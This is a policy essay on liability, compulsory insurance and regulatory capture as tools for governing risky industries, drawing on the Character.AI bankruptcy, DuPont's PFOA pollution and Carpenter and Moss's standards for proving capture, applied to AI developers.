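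An increase of 5–9% also means that the subsidiaries kept most of their restraint. They still had assets to lose, and other environmental rules still applied. Liability clearly influenced these companies, but it was one influence among several. It also depended partly on officials, since the EPA decides which sites to pursue. Large companies left bills unpaid too. Akey and Appel cite EPA claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion against Asarco. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim.

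### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes a wave of earlier claims that the app had contributed to suicides and mental health problems among teenagers. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. But such a valuation consists mostly of hoped-for profits, which a scandal that brings lawsuits can wipe out before any victim collects damages.

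It isn't clear how far the lawsuits caused the collapse, and the company might have failed without them. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) put high costs first and potential liability from lawsuits second.

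The *Garcia* case had settled nine months before the bankruptcy filing, but other claims were still open. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Injured people then usually become unsecured creditors, who share what remains after the company has paid the costs of the bankruptcy and any lenders with collateral. On 4 November the court approved a procedure for selling all or nearly all of the company's assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In early December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court had not yet approved that sale, so it was unclear how much the remaining claimants would receive.

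Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take over a business free of claims against the seller. A chatbot can then keep operating under a new owner while injured people pursue whatever is left of the old company. Selling the assets that might pay them can also create new dangers. According to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*, state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing Character.AI to sell its data.

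The collapse may well deter other developers to some degree, but the most they would expect to lose is the company, even if the harm they could cause is much greater. Claimants have better prospects if they can also sue someone richer, as Megan Garcia did when she named Google as a defendant.

### Harms that never become a claim

Some harm from AI would escape liability even if every company could pay damages. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes several such cases.

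Expected damages can be too small to make a company fund safety research. A discovery about how to make AI safer helps every developer that learns of it, so the company that paid for the work receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a $50 million project would reduce expected liability by $20 million at each of five companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would pay for the project alone. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and charitable funding for such research. The companies could also share the cost, though each would prefer to let the others pay.

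Liability also misses harms that are spread across society. If AI-generated falsehoods distort an election, the harm may be serious, but no individual voter is likely to have a claim. In other cases, the chain of causes is too long. Weil imagines a leading developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. Weaker rivals catch up, the leaders feel pressure to hurry, and one of them eventually skips a precaution and hurts somebody. The publication contributed to the injury, but Weil thinks making the first developer pay would be neither feasible nor appropriate.

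Companies might also move to countries with weaker liability. They could still owe damages wherever their systems hurt people, but a court can do little to collect from a company with no assets within its reach. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Strict safety rules could also drive developers abroad, so the risk of relocation is no reason to prefer regulation to liability. Governments are a separate problem because the law often shields them from lawsuits.

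The most serious limit concerns catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In Shavell's terms, the harm *h* then far exceeds the company's assets *y*, and the threat of damages adds no deterrent beyond the fear of losing the company. If the catastrophe killed enough people or brought down the legal system, there might be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

### Punitive damages after near misses

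Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses to address uninsurable catastrophes. The award would reflect the disaster that could have occurred, so the company would pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened.

In the opening example, the company with both weaknesses skips the $50 million precaution because its expected liability is only $42 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident, which the precaution would also prevent, and courts would again hold the company liable 70% of the time. If they awarded $200 million in punitive damages whenever they held it liable for the small accident, its expected liability would rise by $14 million to $56 million, and it would take the precaution. The company could also afford this award, though it could not afford the full $10 billion.

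To set punitive damages for a near miss, a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to a disaster and how bad the disaster would have been. Experts on AI disagree about both questions, so this method loses part of the advantage Weil claims for liability, that nobody has to settle the size of the risk in advance. American courts may also lack the power to make large enough awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A $200 million punitive award for an accident that did $5 million of harm would be forty times the compensation. Heavy penalties for near misses would also give companies a reason to hide them.

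Weil accepts that having courts punish near misses fails if a danger gives no warning. An AI system that behaved well until it did something catastrophic would produce no near misses to punish.

### Insurance as a private regulator

Compulsory insurance deals with inability to pay more directly. If the company in the opening example had to carry $10 billion of cover, its insurer would face an expected cost of $70 million without the precaution, even if courts held the company liable only 70% of the time. An insurer that could check for the precaution would charge about $70 million less to a company that had taken it, so the company would save money by spending $50 million on the precaution.

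Shavell shows that compulsory full cover leads a company to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful it is. If they can't, the premium is the same however the company behaves, and a fully covered company that cares only about money takes no care at all. Requiring insurance then makes matters worse, because an uninsured company would at least have its own assets to lose. An insurer can easily confirm that a factory has installed a sprinkler, but it is harder to tell whether a power company trains its staff well. AI development involves both kinds of precaution. An insurer could confirm that a developer had run a particular test, but would find it harder to judge whether staff had taken worrying results seriously.

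Texas's bond rule is encouraging evidence that such a requirement can work. But more than 8,000 operators reported production there in the six years before the rule took effect, and insurers could use their record of accidents and violations to estimate risk. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and insurers have no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insuring these companies would prevent more harm than it would cause by making them careless. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gives him a commercial interest in the answer, although he says the company did not fund the research. Insurers sometimes reduce harm by inspecting customers, requiring safety measures and paying for research. In other cases they have set prices too low to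 win business, accepted superficial compliance, or encouraged customers to hide information.

Trout thinks there is much for insurers to correct in AI, because developers are racing for market share, young companies tend to be overconfident, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals. But he doubts that insurers would correct these problems by default. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and wants the requirement to encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. This insurer would have no competitors to undercut. It would also benefit from safety research whichever developer used the results, so it could help with the shortage of research that Weil describes.

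Trout would prefer this insurer to be a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their disasters. But the developers would also own the body that set their safety conditions, and they might all prefer lenient ones, especially if coverage were capped and the public bore any losses above the cap. Trout's proposal would rule out the simplest form of this conflict by banning pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself.

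A legislature would still have to impose the insurance requirement, and someone would have to stop uninsured companies from operating. In Texas, the oil regulator enforced the bond rule through its annual licences. AI companies could also try to capture the officials who enforced an insurance rule. But those officials would find it harder to favour the companies unnoticed, because outsiders can check whether a company holds a policy much more easily than whether it has developed a model safely.

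## DuPont and PFOA: lawsuits and regulators failing together

From 1951 to 2013, the American chemical company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, from its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. For most of that time, neither a court nor a regulator made it pay anything. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Roy Shapira, a law professor at Reichman University, and Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, use the company's internal documents to explain why. Their study tests premise 3, that courts fail independently of regulators. In DuPont's case, courts and regulators failed together for decades, largely for the same reason.

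### What DuPont knew by 1984

PFOA doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont poured it into the Ohio River, buried it in landfills that leaked into wells, and sent it up smokestacks. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the unborn young of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had defects in their eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and some samples contained PFOA.

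That May, the heads of nine business units met company scientists and lawyers at headquarters. They could have stopped using PFOA, or kept using it but cut emissions, but DuPont carried on as before. According to EWG (2003), a campaign group that drew on company records, the plant's emissions rose from 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999.

The people at the meeting may not have believed they were harming anyone. *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), written by a DuPont employee, records a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. The charts attached to the summary mentioned the rat study but not the two babies. The summary also records a consensus that corporate image and liability would decide what DuPont did. Schmid expected the company to eliminate its emissions eventually, in some way that didn't hurt the business.

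### How polluting could pay

According to the meeting papers, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales compare this cost with the sanctions DuPont eventually paid, after adjusting both for time.

A company that can earn interest would rather pay a dollar later than now. If it earns a rate *r*, it can cover a payment of *A* due in *t* years by setting aside *A* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, which is the payment's present value. US Treasury bills paid 9.8% in 1984. At that rate, $4.57 set aside that year would cover a $100 payment in 2017.

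| Payment | Amount | Present value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Incinerator | $1 million, then $1 million a year | $18.8 million |
| Sanctions in 2005 | About $473 million | About $66 million |
| Sanctions in 2017 | $670 million | About $31 million |

The 2005 figure consists of $107 million to settle a class action over drinking water, $350 million for a health study and medical monitoring, and $16.5 million to settle with the EPA. In 2017 DuPont settled about 3,500 lawsuits from people who had fallen ill. For the incinerator, Shapira and Zingales use a rate of 5.6%, which is the Treasury rate minus expected inflation of 4.2%, because they assume its running costs would rise with prices.

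The sanctions add up to about $97 million in 1984 terms, or roughly $100 million. Even if DuPont had foreseen how large the payments would be, polluting would have had a lower expected cost than the $18.8 million incinerator as long as the company thought its chance of having to pay was below about 19%.

Shapira and Zingales illustrate the effect of delay by equating $1 billion in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. This is slightly imprecise because DuPont owed much of the money in 2005. If DuPont had paid the full $1 billion in 2017, it would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have been about 41%.

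For the public, cutting the emissions was clearly worthwhile. Shapira and Zingales put the cost of the illnesses at $369 million in 1984 terms. Their estimate covers only six diseases, including 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year, among the 70,000 people most exposed, and values each life lost at $3.6 million. It excludes environmental damage and everyone who lived further away. Giving up PFOA would have cost DuPont about $1.1 billion in profits, so on these figures the best choice was to keep making Teflon and burn the emissions.

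Some of the inputs are doubtful, but correcting them tends to make polluting look even more profitable. The incinerator would have treated only exhaust from the plant's dryers, and Schmid's charts show that as much PFOA went into water as into the air. It also could not have removed DuPont's liability for the previous 32 years, which Schmid treated as already incurred. If the incinerator would have prevented only half of the sanctions, building it would have been worthwhile for DuPont only if the company saw at least a 38% chance of punishment, even though half of the $369 million in harm would still have been almost ten times the incinerator's cost.

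The $350 million for the study and monitoring is also uncertain. According to *DuPont Shareholders Know More*, the class action initially cost $108 million, and any further payments depended on what a panel of scientists found. The break-even chance also depends on the interest rate. An appendix to the article gives 13.5% as the rate on ten-year Treasury debt in May 1984, and using that rate for both the sanctions and the incinerator raises the break-even chance to about 27%.

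Nobody knows what chance of punishment DuPont's managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19%, because the company paid so much only after four unlikely events:

- The farmers who first sued found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection.
- DuPont's staff wrote candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them.
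- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent $70 million of settlement money on research, paying residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions.

If each of the four events had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would happen about 6% of the time. But multiplying the chances of each step makes almost any detailed history look improbable, and the pollution could have been discovered in other ways. For instance, 3M publicly announced that it would phase out PFOA after one of its employees had reported concerns to the regulator.

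An amnesty the EPA announced in 1991 provides better evidence. It let chemical companies report risks late without full penalties, and they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding such reports on a large scale and were usually not punished for it.

### Why nobody stopped it

The lawsuits came too late. The Tennants, who farmed next to a DuPont landfill, sued after their cattle died in the 1990s. DuPont's first large settlement followed in 2005, and its largest in 2017. Some of this delay was unavoidable, since cancers take years to develop and the neighbours had never heard of PFOA, but DuPont also lengthened it. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down. During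 the litigation, DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed evidence, and the judge decided to tell jurors to assume that the evidence would have hurt DuPont's case.

DuPont also moved its PFOA business into a new company, Chemours, before the largest payments fell due. The Intercept's *DuPont May Dodge Toxic Lawsuits by Pulling a Disappearing Act* (2016) reports that Chemours took on operations with 19% of DuPont's sales but 62% of its environmental liabilities. Victims therefore risked ending up with claims against a company that couldn't pay them.

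Regulators had little means of finding the problem themselves. DuPont had helped shape the main federal law on chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which treated chemicals already in use, including PFOA, as safe until somebody showed otherwise. The EPA could not require tests of these chemicals or impose limits on them without evidence of substantial risk, and it relied on the companies to report that evidence. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect. In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont directly for "known toxicological information" about the chemical. DuPont replied a month later but left out its 1981 data on pregnant workers.

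The EPA learned of those data in March 2001, when Bilott sent it documents from his lawsuit. In *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, the EPA's head of enforcement, Nakayama (2005), calculated that DuPont could in theory owe $183.8 million for withholding the data for almost 20 years. But a five-year time limit might have reduced this to $16.6 million, and a judge who thought the data less important might have reduced it to $6.1 million. The EPA's amnesty also made it unclear whether DuPont had to report what it found in people's drinking water.

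EPA settled eight alleged violations by DuPont for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million for environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest of its kind it had ever obtained. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

People also moved between DuPont and its regulators. The West Virginia official who signed an early agreement with the company later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out. Several DuPont lawyers went to work for the state regulator, where they monitored compliance with the same agreement. DuPont also hired two former senior EPA officials to handle its communications with regulators. Shapira and Zingales accept that such moves don't always weaken enforcement, and it's hard to tell how much difference these moves made.

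Fear for their reputations might still have restrained DuPont's managers, but the national press did not take up the story until 2003, and by then 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found that the coverage did not connect the other ten with the pollution. Victims could not get local journalists to take up the story in a town where DuPont was the biggest employer and the main advertiser. EWG reports that DuPont also asked a court to stop a lawyer from speaking at a public meeting, citing the likely media coverage. A public relations firm advised the company to retain leading scientists, partly so that they could not advise the people suing it.

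### Why a backup fails when the company holds the evidence

Victims, officials and journalists all needed to know what was in the water, and for decades only DuPont and 3M could have told them. Shapira and Zingales identify this control over information as the main reason lawsuits, regulation and reputation failed together.

Safeguards protect less when they share a cause of failure, even if that cause affects only some products. Suppose that regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity each fail to stop 30% of dangerous products. If their failures were unrelated, fewer than 3% of dangerous products would get past all three. Now suppose that for one in five of these products, only the company knows about the danger, and that each safeguard fails 90% of the time for those products and 15% of the time for the rest. Each safeguard still fails 30% of the time overall, but about 15% of dangerous products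 now get past all three. Nearly all of these are products whose dangers only the company knows about, so another safeguard that needs the same information would help very little.

A regulator's failure can also weaken lawsuits. After the first complaints about the pollution, DuPont and the state regulator jointly appointed a team to investigate, which helped the company stall the litigation. The team raised the acceptable level of PFOA in water from 1 part per billion to 150, which made pollution far above DuPont's old limit look harmless. A court-ordered search of the team leader's computer later revealed that she had originally favoured 1 part per billion.

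The same connections worked against DuPont once the evidence came out. Bilott sent the documents to the EPA, the press reported on them, and the coverage encouraged more victims to sue. The strongest point in favour of liability in this case is that Bilott used a private lawsuit to uncover what the regulator had missed and gave it the evidence to act. But he did so after half a century of pollution, so liability was much more useful for exposing the danger than for preventing it.

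Secrecy explains only part of the failure. PFOA's dangers had been public for about two decades when the EPA announced that it would delay the deadline for meeting its limits on PFOA in drinking water until 2031, according to Inside Climate News' *Amid Federal PFAS Rollbacks, New Jersey Scores Record $2 Billion DuPont Settlement*. The Justice Department has alleged that Chemours plants, including the one in West Virginia, broke pollution rules for more than a decade. But other controls have become stronger. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to make polluters liable for PFOA under the Superfund law (Leopold, Phillips and colleagues, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS*). Publicity lets officials and courts act, but companies can still resist them.

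### How much one case can prove

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont as a "least likely" case because it was rich, well regarded and known for thinking long term, so the usual theories would predict that it would behave well. If the threat of lawsuits couldn't restrain DuPont, it may do even less to restrain companies with less to lose.

Although DuPont was an unlikely offender, lawsuits and regulators were more likely to fail with PFOA than with most hazards, because the harms of an invisible chemical that causes common diseases years later are especially hard to trace. Shapira and Zingales could also study the company so closely only because litigation had exposed its files. When the threat of a lawsuit persuades a company to install an incinerator, nobody sues and no such files appear. Shapira and Zingales don't claim to know how often lawsuits and regulation fail together, and one case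 isn't enough to estimate it.

The DuPont case applies more closely to technology companies when the people harmed cannot easily see the harm. A job applicant rejected by a faulty algorithm may never learn that the employer used one, just as people drank DuPont's water without knowing it contained PFOA. The comparison is weaker for chatbots, because a family can often read what a chatbot wrote to a child.

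There is also no record of anyone at DuPont making the calculation that Shapira and Zingales reconstruct. They acknowledge that the documents don't clearly show a conscious decision to harm people, and Bilott came to think that the chief executive had not known the worst. Managers who sincerely think a product is harmless expect no damages, so the threat of larger damages won't deter them. But DuPont's managers had at least considered the possibility of harm. Company slides from June 1984, *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems*, list no known health effects at current levels, but also "concern about longer range" and the risk of lawsuits and bad press. The company avoided research that might have settled the question.

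A defender of liability could reply that DuPont eventually paid, and that the payments are still growing. Tabuchi (2025) reports that DuPont, Chemours and Corteva agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years for pollution in the state, and to set aside $475 million in case any of them defaulted. In August 2026, a federal judge approved that settlement and another with 3M, according to Taft's *Federal Judge Approves $2.5B in New Jersey PFAS Settlements* (2026).

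The $875 million will help clean up the state, but it could hardly have influenced anyone in 1984. If the companies pay it in equal instalments from 2026, its present value in 1984 is about $7 million at the 9.8% rate.

### Why larger penalties can lead to more concealment

A larger penalty is the obvious remedy for a low chance of punishment, but it also gives a company more reason to hide the evidence. Suppose a company in DuPont's position faces a 15% chance of punishment if it pollutes openly, and can reduce that chance to 2% by spending $14 million on concealment. Assume for simplicity that the incinerator would remove all of its liability.

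| Penalty | Expected cost of polluting openly | Expected cost of polluting and hiding it | Cost of the incinerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $15 million | $16 million | $18.8 million |
| $200 million | $30 million | $18 million | $18.8 million |
| $300 million | $45 million | $20 million | $18.8 million |

Doubling the penalty from $100 million to $200 million makes the company hide its pollution instead of reducing it. At $300 million, it builds the incinerator. A large enough penalty can work, but courts may not impose it and the company may not be able to pay it. Juries also tend to base punitive damages on a defendant's wealth instead of its chance of escaping liability. In the PFOA trials, the victims' only expert witness on the size of the award focused on how much money DuPont made per minute.

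### Getting the evidence out sooner

Shapira and Zingales therefore prefer measures that bring out information or make delay less profitable. One is to reward insiders through a pollution law similar to the US False Claims Act, which lets a person who knows of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep at least 15% of what a successful case recovers. Since the insider could go straight to court, the case would depend less on a regulator that might be captured.

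Many of DuPont's scientists and lawyers knew about PFOA, and one employee later admitted keeping quiet because the job supported a family. Shapira and Zingales guess that somebody would have spoken up if offered tens of millions of dollars.

The EPA's case suggests that the reward could have been much smaller. A 15% share of the theoretical maximum penalty for withholding the pregnancy data would have been about $28 million, but 15% of the penalty DuPont actually paid was about $1.5 million. An insider who reported promptly would also have earned less, because the maximum grew each day DuPont withheld the data. In May 1984 the maximum was about $27 million, so the reward would have been about $4 million at most. To attract the earliest and most useful warnings, a legislature would probably have to guarantee a substantial minimum payment.

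Another proposal is to make companies pay more interest on damages. Prejudgment interest covers the time from when a victim's claim arises until the court's judgment. Most state legislatures cap it, and courts usually award simple interest, which is not charged on interest already owed. At 9.8%, a debt of $100 grows over 33 years to about $423 with simple interest but almost $2,200 with compound interest. Only compound interest at a realistic rate removes the financial reward for delay. Shapira and Zingales want courts to award it more readily and to consider using the company's own borrowing rate.

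Reducing delay can make sanctions a much stronger deterrent. By one estimate, if DuPont had paid ten years earlier, the 1984 value of its sanctions would have risen to $255 million and the break-even chance of punishment would have fallen from 19% to 7.4%. But charging interest on damages only discourages a company from dragging out a claim that somebody has brought, and does nothing for people who never discover why they are ill. If a cancer appears 20 years after the pollution, interest would normally start only once the victim has a claim.

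Shapira and Zingales also propose taxing a percentage of any settlement that includes a promise of silence, with exemptions or lower rates where people have a legitimate interest in privacy. A company that fears many lawsuits will pay the first claimant extra to keep quiet, and the claimant has little reason to refuse, because a warning would benefit strangers.

Some scholars argue that secret settlements still deter companies, because a shrewd claimant can demand as much as the company would save by avoiding all the later claims. Shapira and Zingales reply that claimants can do this only if they know how many other victims there are. The Tennants knew only that their cattle were dying, so they could not have known how much to demand.

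The tax would work best where silence was worth little to the company. If disclosure could bring thousands more claims, as it did for DuPont, the company might pay the tax to avoid it. It could also settle before handing over any documents, which would leave the claimant with little to disclose.

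## What it takes to show that a regulator has been captured

Regulators failed to stop DuPont's pollution for decades, but it is harder to say whether DuPont had captured them. Staff moved between the company and its regulators, which suggests capture, but the EPA also had weak powers and lacked evidence, which suggests other causes. People may abandon a regulator that still protects them if they diagnose capture too easily, or keep trusting one that doesn't if they demand too much proof.

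Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that most people diagnose regulatory capture too easily. They compare it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before his death. Detectives would have good reason to question the son, but the argument alone could not convict him. Similarly, an official who makes decisions that please an industry and then takes a job there deserves suspicion, but this alone does not prove capture.

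### What a claim of capture has to prove

Anyone who alleges capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense should explain what the public interest required and show that policy repeatedly moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose an agency stops requiring heater apps to pass a shut-off test. To show that the agency has been captured, a critic would first have to argue that the test was worth having, perhaps by comparing the fires it prevented with its cost. Because a single decision that favours the companies isn't enough, the critic would also need to show a pattern, such as the agency dropping the test, cutting inspections and ignoring complaints. Finally, the critic would need evidence that the heater companies pushed for these changes and influenced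 the agency. That evidence might include meeting records or a company draft that reappeared in the agency's rule.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Some would measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by economists' cost-benefit analysis. Carpenter and Moss accept either, if the critic states a view clearly enough for others to prove it wrong. In an essay republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more practical stand-in, the intent of the statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means an industry has moved policy away from what the statute was meant to achieve.

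This makes the comparison easier, but it fails if the industry also shaped the statute. DuPont helped shape the 1976 chemicals law, so an EPA that followed it faithfully would not have counted as captured under Carpenter's test. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor at Wake Forest University, describes a similar problem in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012). The Minerals Management Service had to promote offshore drilling as well as keep it safe, and strict enforcement would have slowed the drilling. For advanced AI, there may be no statute to use for the comparison, especially if companies have persuaded a legislature not to pass one.

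Even the best-known example is open to doubt. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry into the American airline business until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting their standard. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that companies generally had heavy influence over regulators like the Board that oversaw them. But Carpenter and Moss find no firm proof that the airlines' efforts produced the Board's policies.

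### What can look like capture

People most often confuse capture with influence. An agency that changes a rule because a company has pointed out a real flaw is doing its job. Capture is also different from corruption. An official can take a bribe without changing any policy, and an honest official can serve an industry's interests because the industry has misled her.

Regulators can also benefit an industry by mistake. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), law professor James Kwak examines the deregulation that preceded the 2007–2009 financial crisis and notes that a bad outcome doesn't prove that a policy was bad when officials chose it. He doubts that the crisis was merely bad luck, but accepts that there were plausible arguments for many of the policies at the time.

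Sometimes the industry and the public want the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later scholars took this as a classic case of established stations shutting out competitors. Wallach reports that Moss and Jonathan Decker found a different explanation in the historical record. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs wanted to keep the frequencies for themselves. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the evidence of capture in this case "essentially zero".

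### Strong and weak capture

Once there is good evidence of capture, the next decision is whether to repair the regulator or replace it. Moss and Carpenter subtract a regulation's costs, *K*, and the value lost through capture, *C*, from its benefits, *B*. If *B* − *K* − *C* is positive, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and capture is weak. If it is negative, capture is strong.

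| Regulation | Benefits | Costs | Lost through capture | What remains | Type of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable rule, badly weakened | $100 million | $40 million | $45 million | $15 million | Weak |
| Marginal rule, slightly distorted | $50 million | $45 million | $10 million | −$5 million | Strong |

In this made-up example, the rule that the industry damaged more is the one worth keeping. Abolishing it because of capture would cost the public another $15 million.

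Strong capture justifies abolishing the regulation or the agency, but not necessarily leaving the industry unregulated. If companies have captured an agency in order to weaken safety rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, abolishing the rules gives the companies what they wanted. A new agency may be the better remedy. The US Interior Department replaced the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

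Moss and Carpenter allow the cutoff between strong and weak capture to be above zero when there is a better alternative to the regulation. If the alternative is to rely on lawsuits, as Senator Hawley first proposed, the cutoff is the value of what lawsuits would achieve alone. If they would leave the public $20 million better off, the weakened rule, worth $15 million, would be a poor substitute. But a country can usually have both, so the rule is still worth keeping if it adds to what lawsuits achieve. It might not add anything if companies could use compliance with it as a defence in court.

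Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare because they find little credible evidence of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but with a standard of proof that hardly any case can meet, they would find little credible evidence even if strong capture were common.

### Why an industry's gain is not proof

Stigler proposed a much easier test than Carpenter and Moss did. In a 1975 note on his theory, he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this test, a rule that enriched large companies was meant to enrich them.

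The economist W. Kip Viscusi reasoned in a similar way about American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. By 1992 the large companies had paid to comply and no longer asked for changes. Viscusi presumed they liked the rule because newcomers would have to pay the same costs. This is plausible, but Carpenter and Moss point out that the rule could also have survived because the public supported it, or because American government makes any rule hard to change.

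In *Economic perspectives on the politics of regulation* (1989), the economist Roger Noll identified the underlying mistake. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is "virtually certain to succeed". For example, the companies that sell testing equipment gain if the agency keeps the shut-off test, and the heater companies gain if it drops the test. If any gain were proof of capture, every regulator would be captured and no evidence could show otherwise.

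Another shortcut is to infer capture from a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He added that as the commission grew older, it would be increasingly inclined to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, and a senator has read it out in the Senate.

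Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter is only a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter. It is decent evidence that at least one railway adviser hoped to use the commission, but not of what the commission later did. Olney also gave another reason for the commission's weakness in 1892, which was that the courts had limited its powers.

### How an honest regulator can favour large companies

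Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, tested Stigler's reasoning with a mathematical model of a regulator that approves new drugs. Carpenter first assumes that all companies have equal political influence, and compares companies whose drugs are equally safe. Larger and older companies still get their drugs approved sooner.

The regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe. If it approves a dangerous drug, a later recall won't restore that reputation, so it treats approval as final. But patients want treatment and delay makes them angry, so the regulator has to decide when it has learned enough about a drug.

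It learns from trials. Each drug has a true level of danger, which the regulator can't see directly because chance also affects how many people in a trial come to harm. After *t* years of trials, its remaining uncertainty is

*S(t)* = 1 / (1/*v* + *t*/*σ*²)

where *v* is its uncertainty at the start and *σ*² measures the role of chance in the trials. The regulator approves the drug once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict at first, when waiting would teach the regulator a lot, and loosens as there is less left to learn.

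A company's size matters because the starting uncertainty *v* has two parts, one about the drug and one about how carefully the company works. The regulator learns about a company from each application, and large companies submit more of them. Suppose that each part equals 1 for an unknown company and that *σ*² is also 1. Then *v* is 2, and the regulator's uncertainty falls to 0.25 after three and a half years. For a company the regulator knows thoroughly, *v* is close to 1, and the uncertainty falls to 0.25 after about three years. Up to a limit, this advantage can outweigh a poor safety record, because the regulator gains less by waiting when it already knows how risky a company's work tends to be.

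The first drug for a disease also tends to be approved faster than later ones. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing the regulator once they have a drug that works for them. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them, its approval satisfies 60,000 people. A better drug that cures 80% would then satisfy only 32,000 of the remaining 40,000. The regulator is under less pressure to hurry, so the better drug tends to wait longer. Large companies benefit again, since they are more often first to treat a new disease.

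Carpenter's model also suggests two ways to tell an honest regulator from a captured one. If large companies have an advantage because the regulator is more familiar with them, that advantage should shrink or vanish when researchers compare companies that have submitted equal numbers of drugs. And the advantage of being first should depend on how well patients are organised if the regulator is honest, but on how well the companies are organised if it is captured.

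Carpenter's model shows that quick approvals for large companies are weak evidence of capture. An agency that licensed AI systems might well come to favour the few developers it dealt with most, even if none of them had lobbied it. But the model doesn't show that any actual drug regulator is independent. Carpenter accepts that political influence can add to the advantages he describes, and he takes the flow of applications as given, although a strict regulator would discourage some of them.

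### When an AI company supports a rule that burdens its rivals

Suppose an agency is considering a rule that every AI developer must pay $5 million for outside safety tests before releasing a model. A large AI company supports the rule. It can easily afford the tests, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank can't.

The large company would gain, but by Noll's argument this does not prove capture. If the start-up's model could do as much damage as the large company's, the tests might be worth their cost, even after counting the loss of competition. The rule would then serve the public and would not be capture, even if the large company supported it mainly to get rid of rivals.

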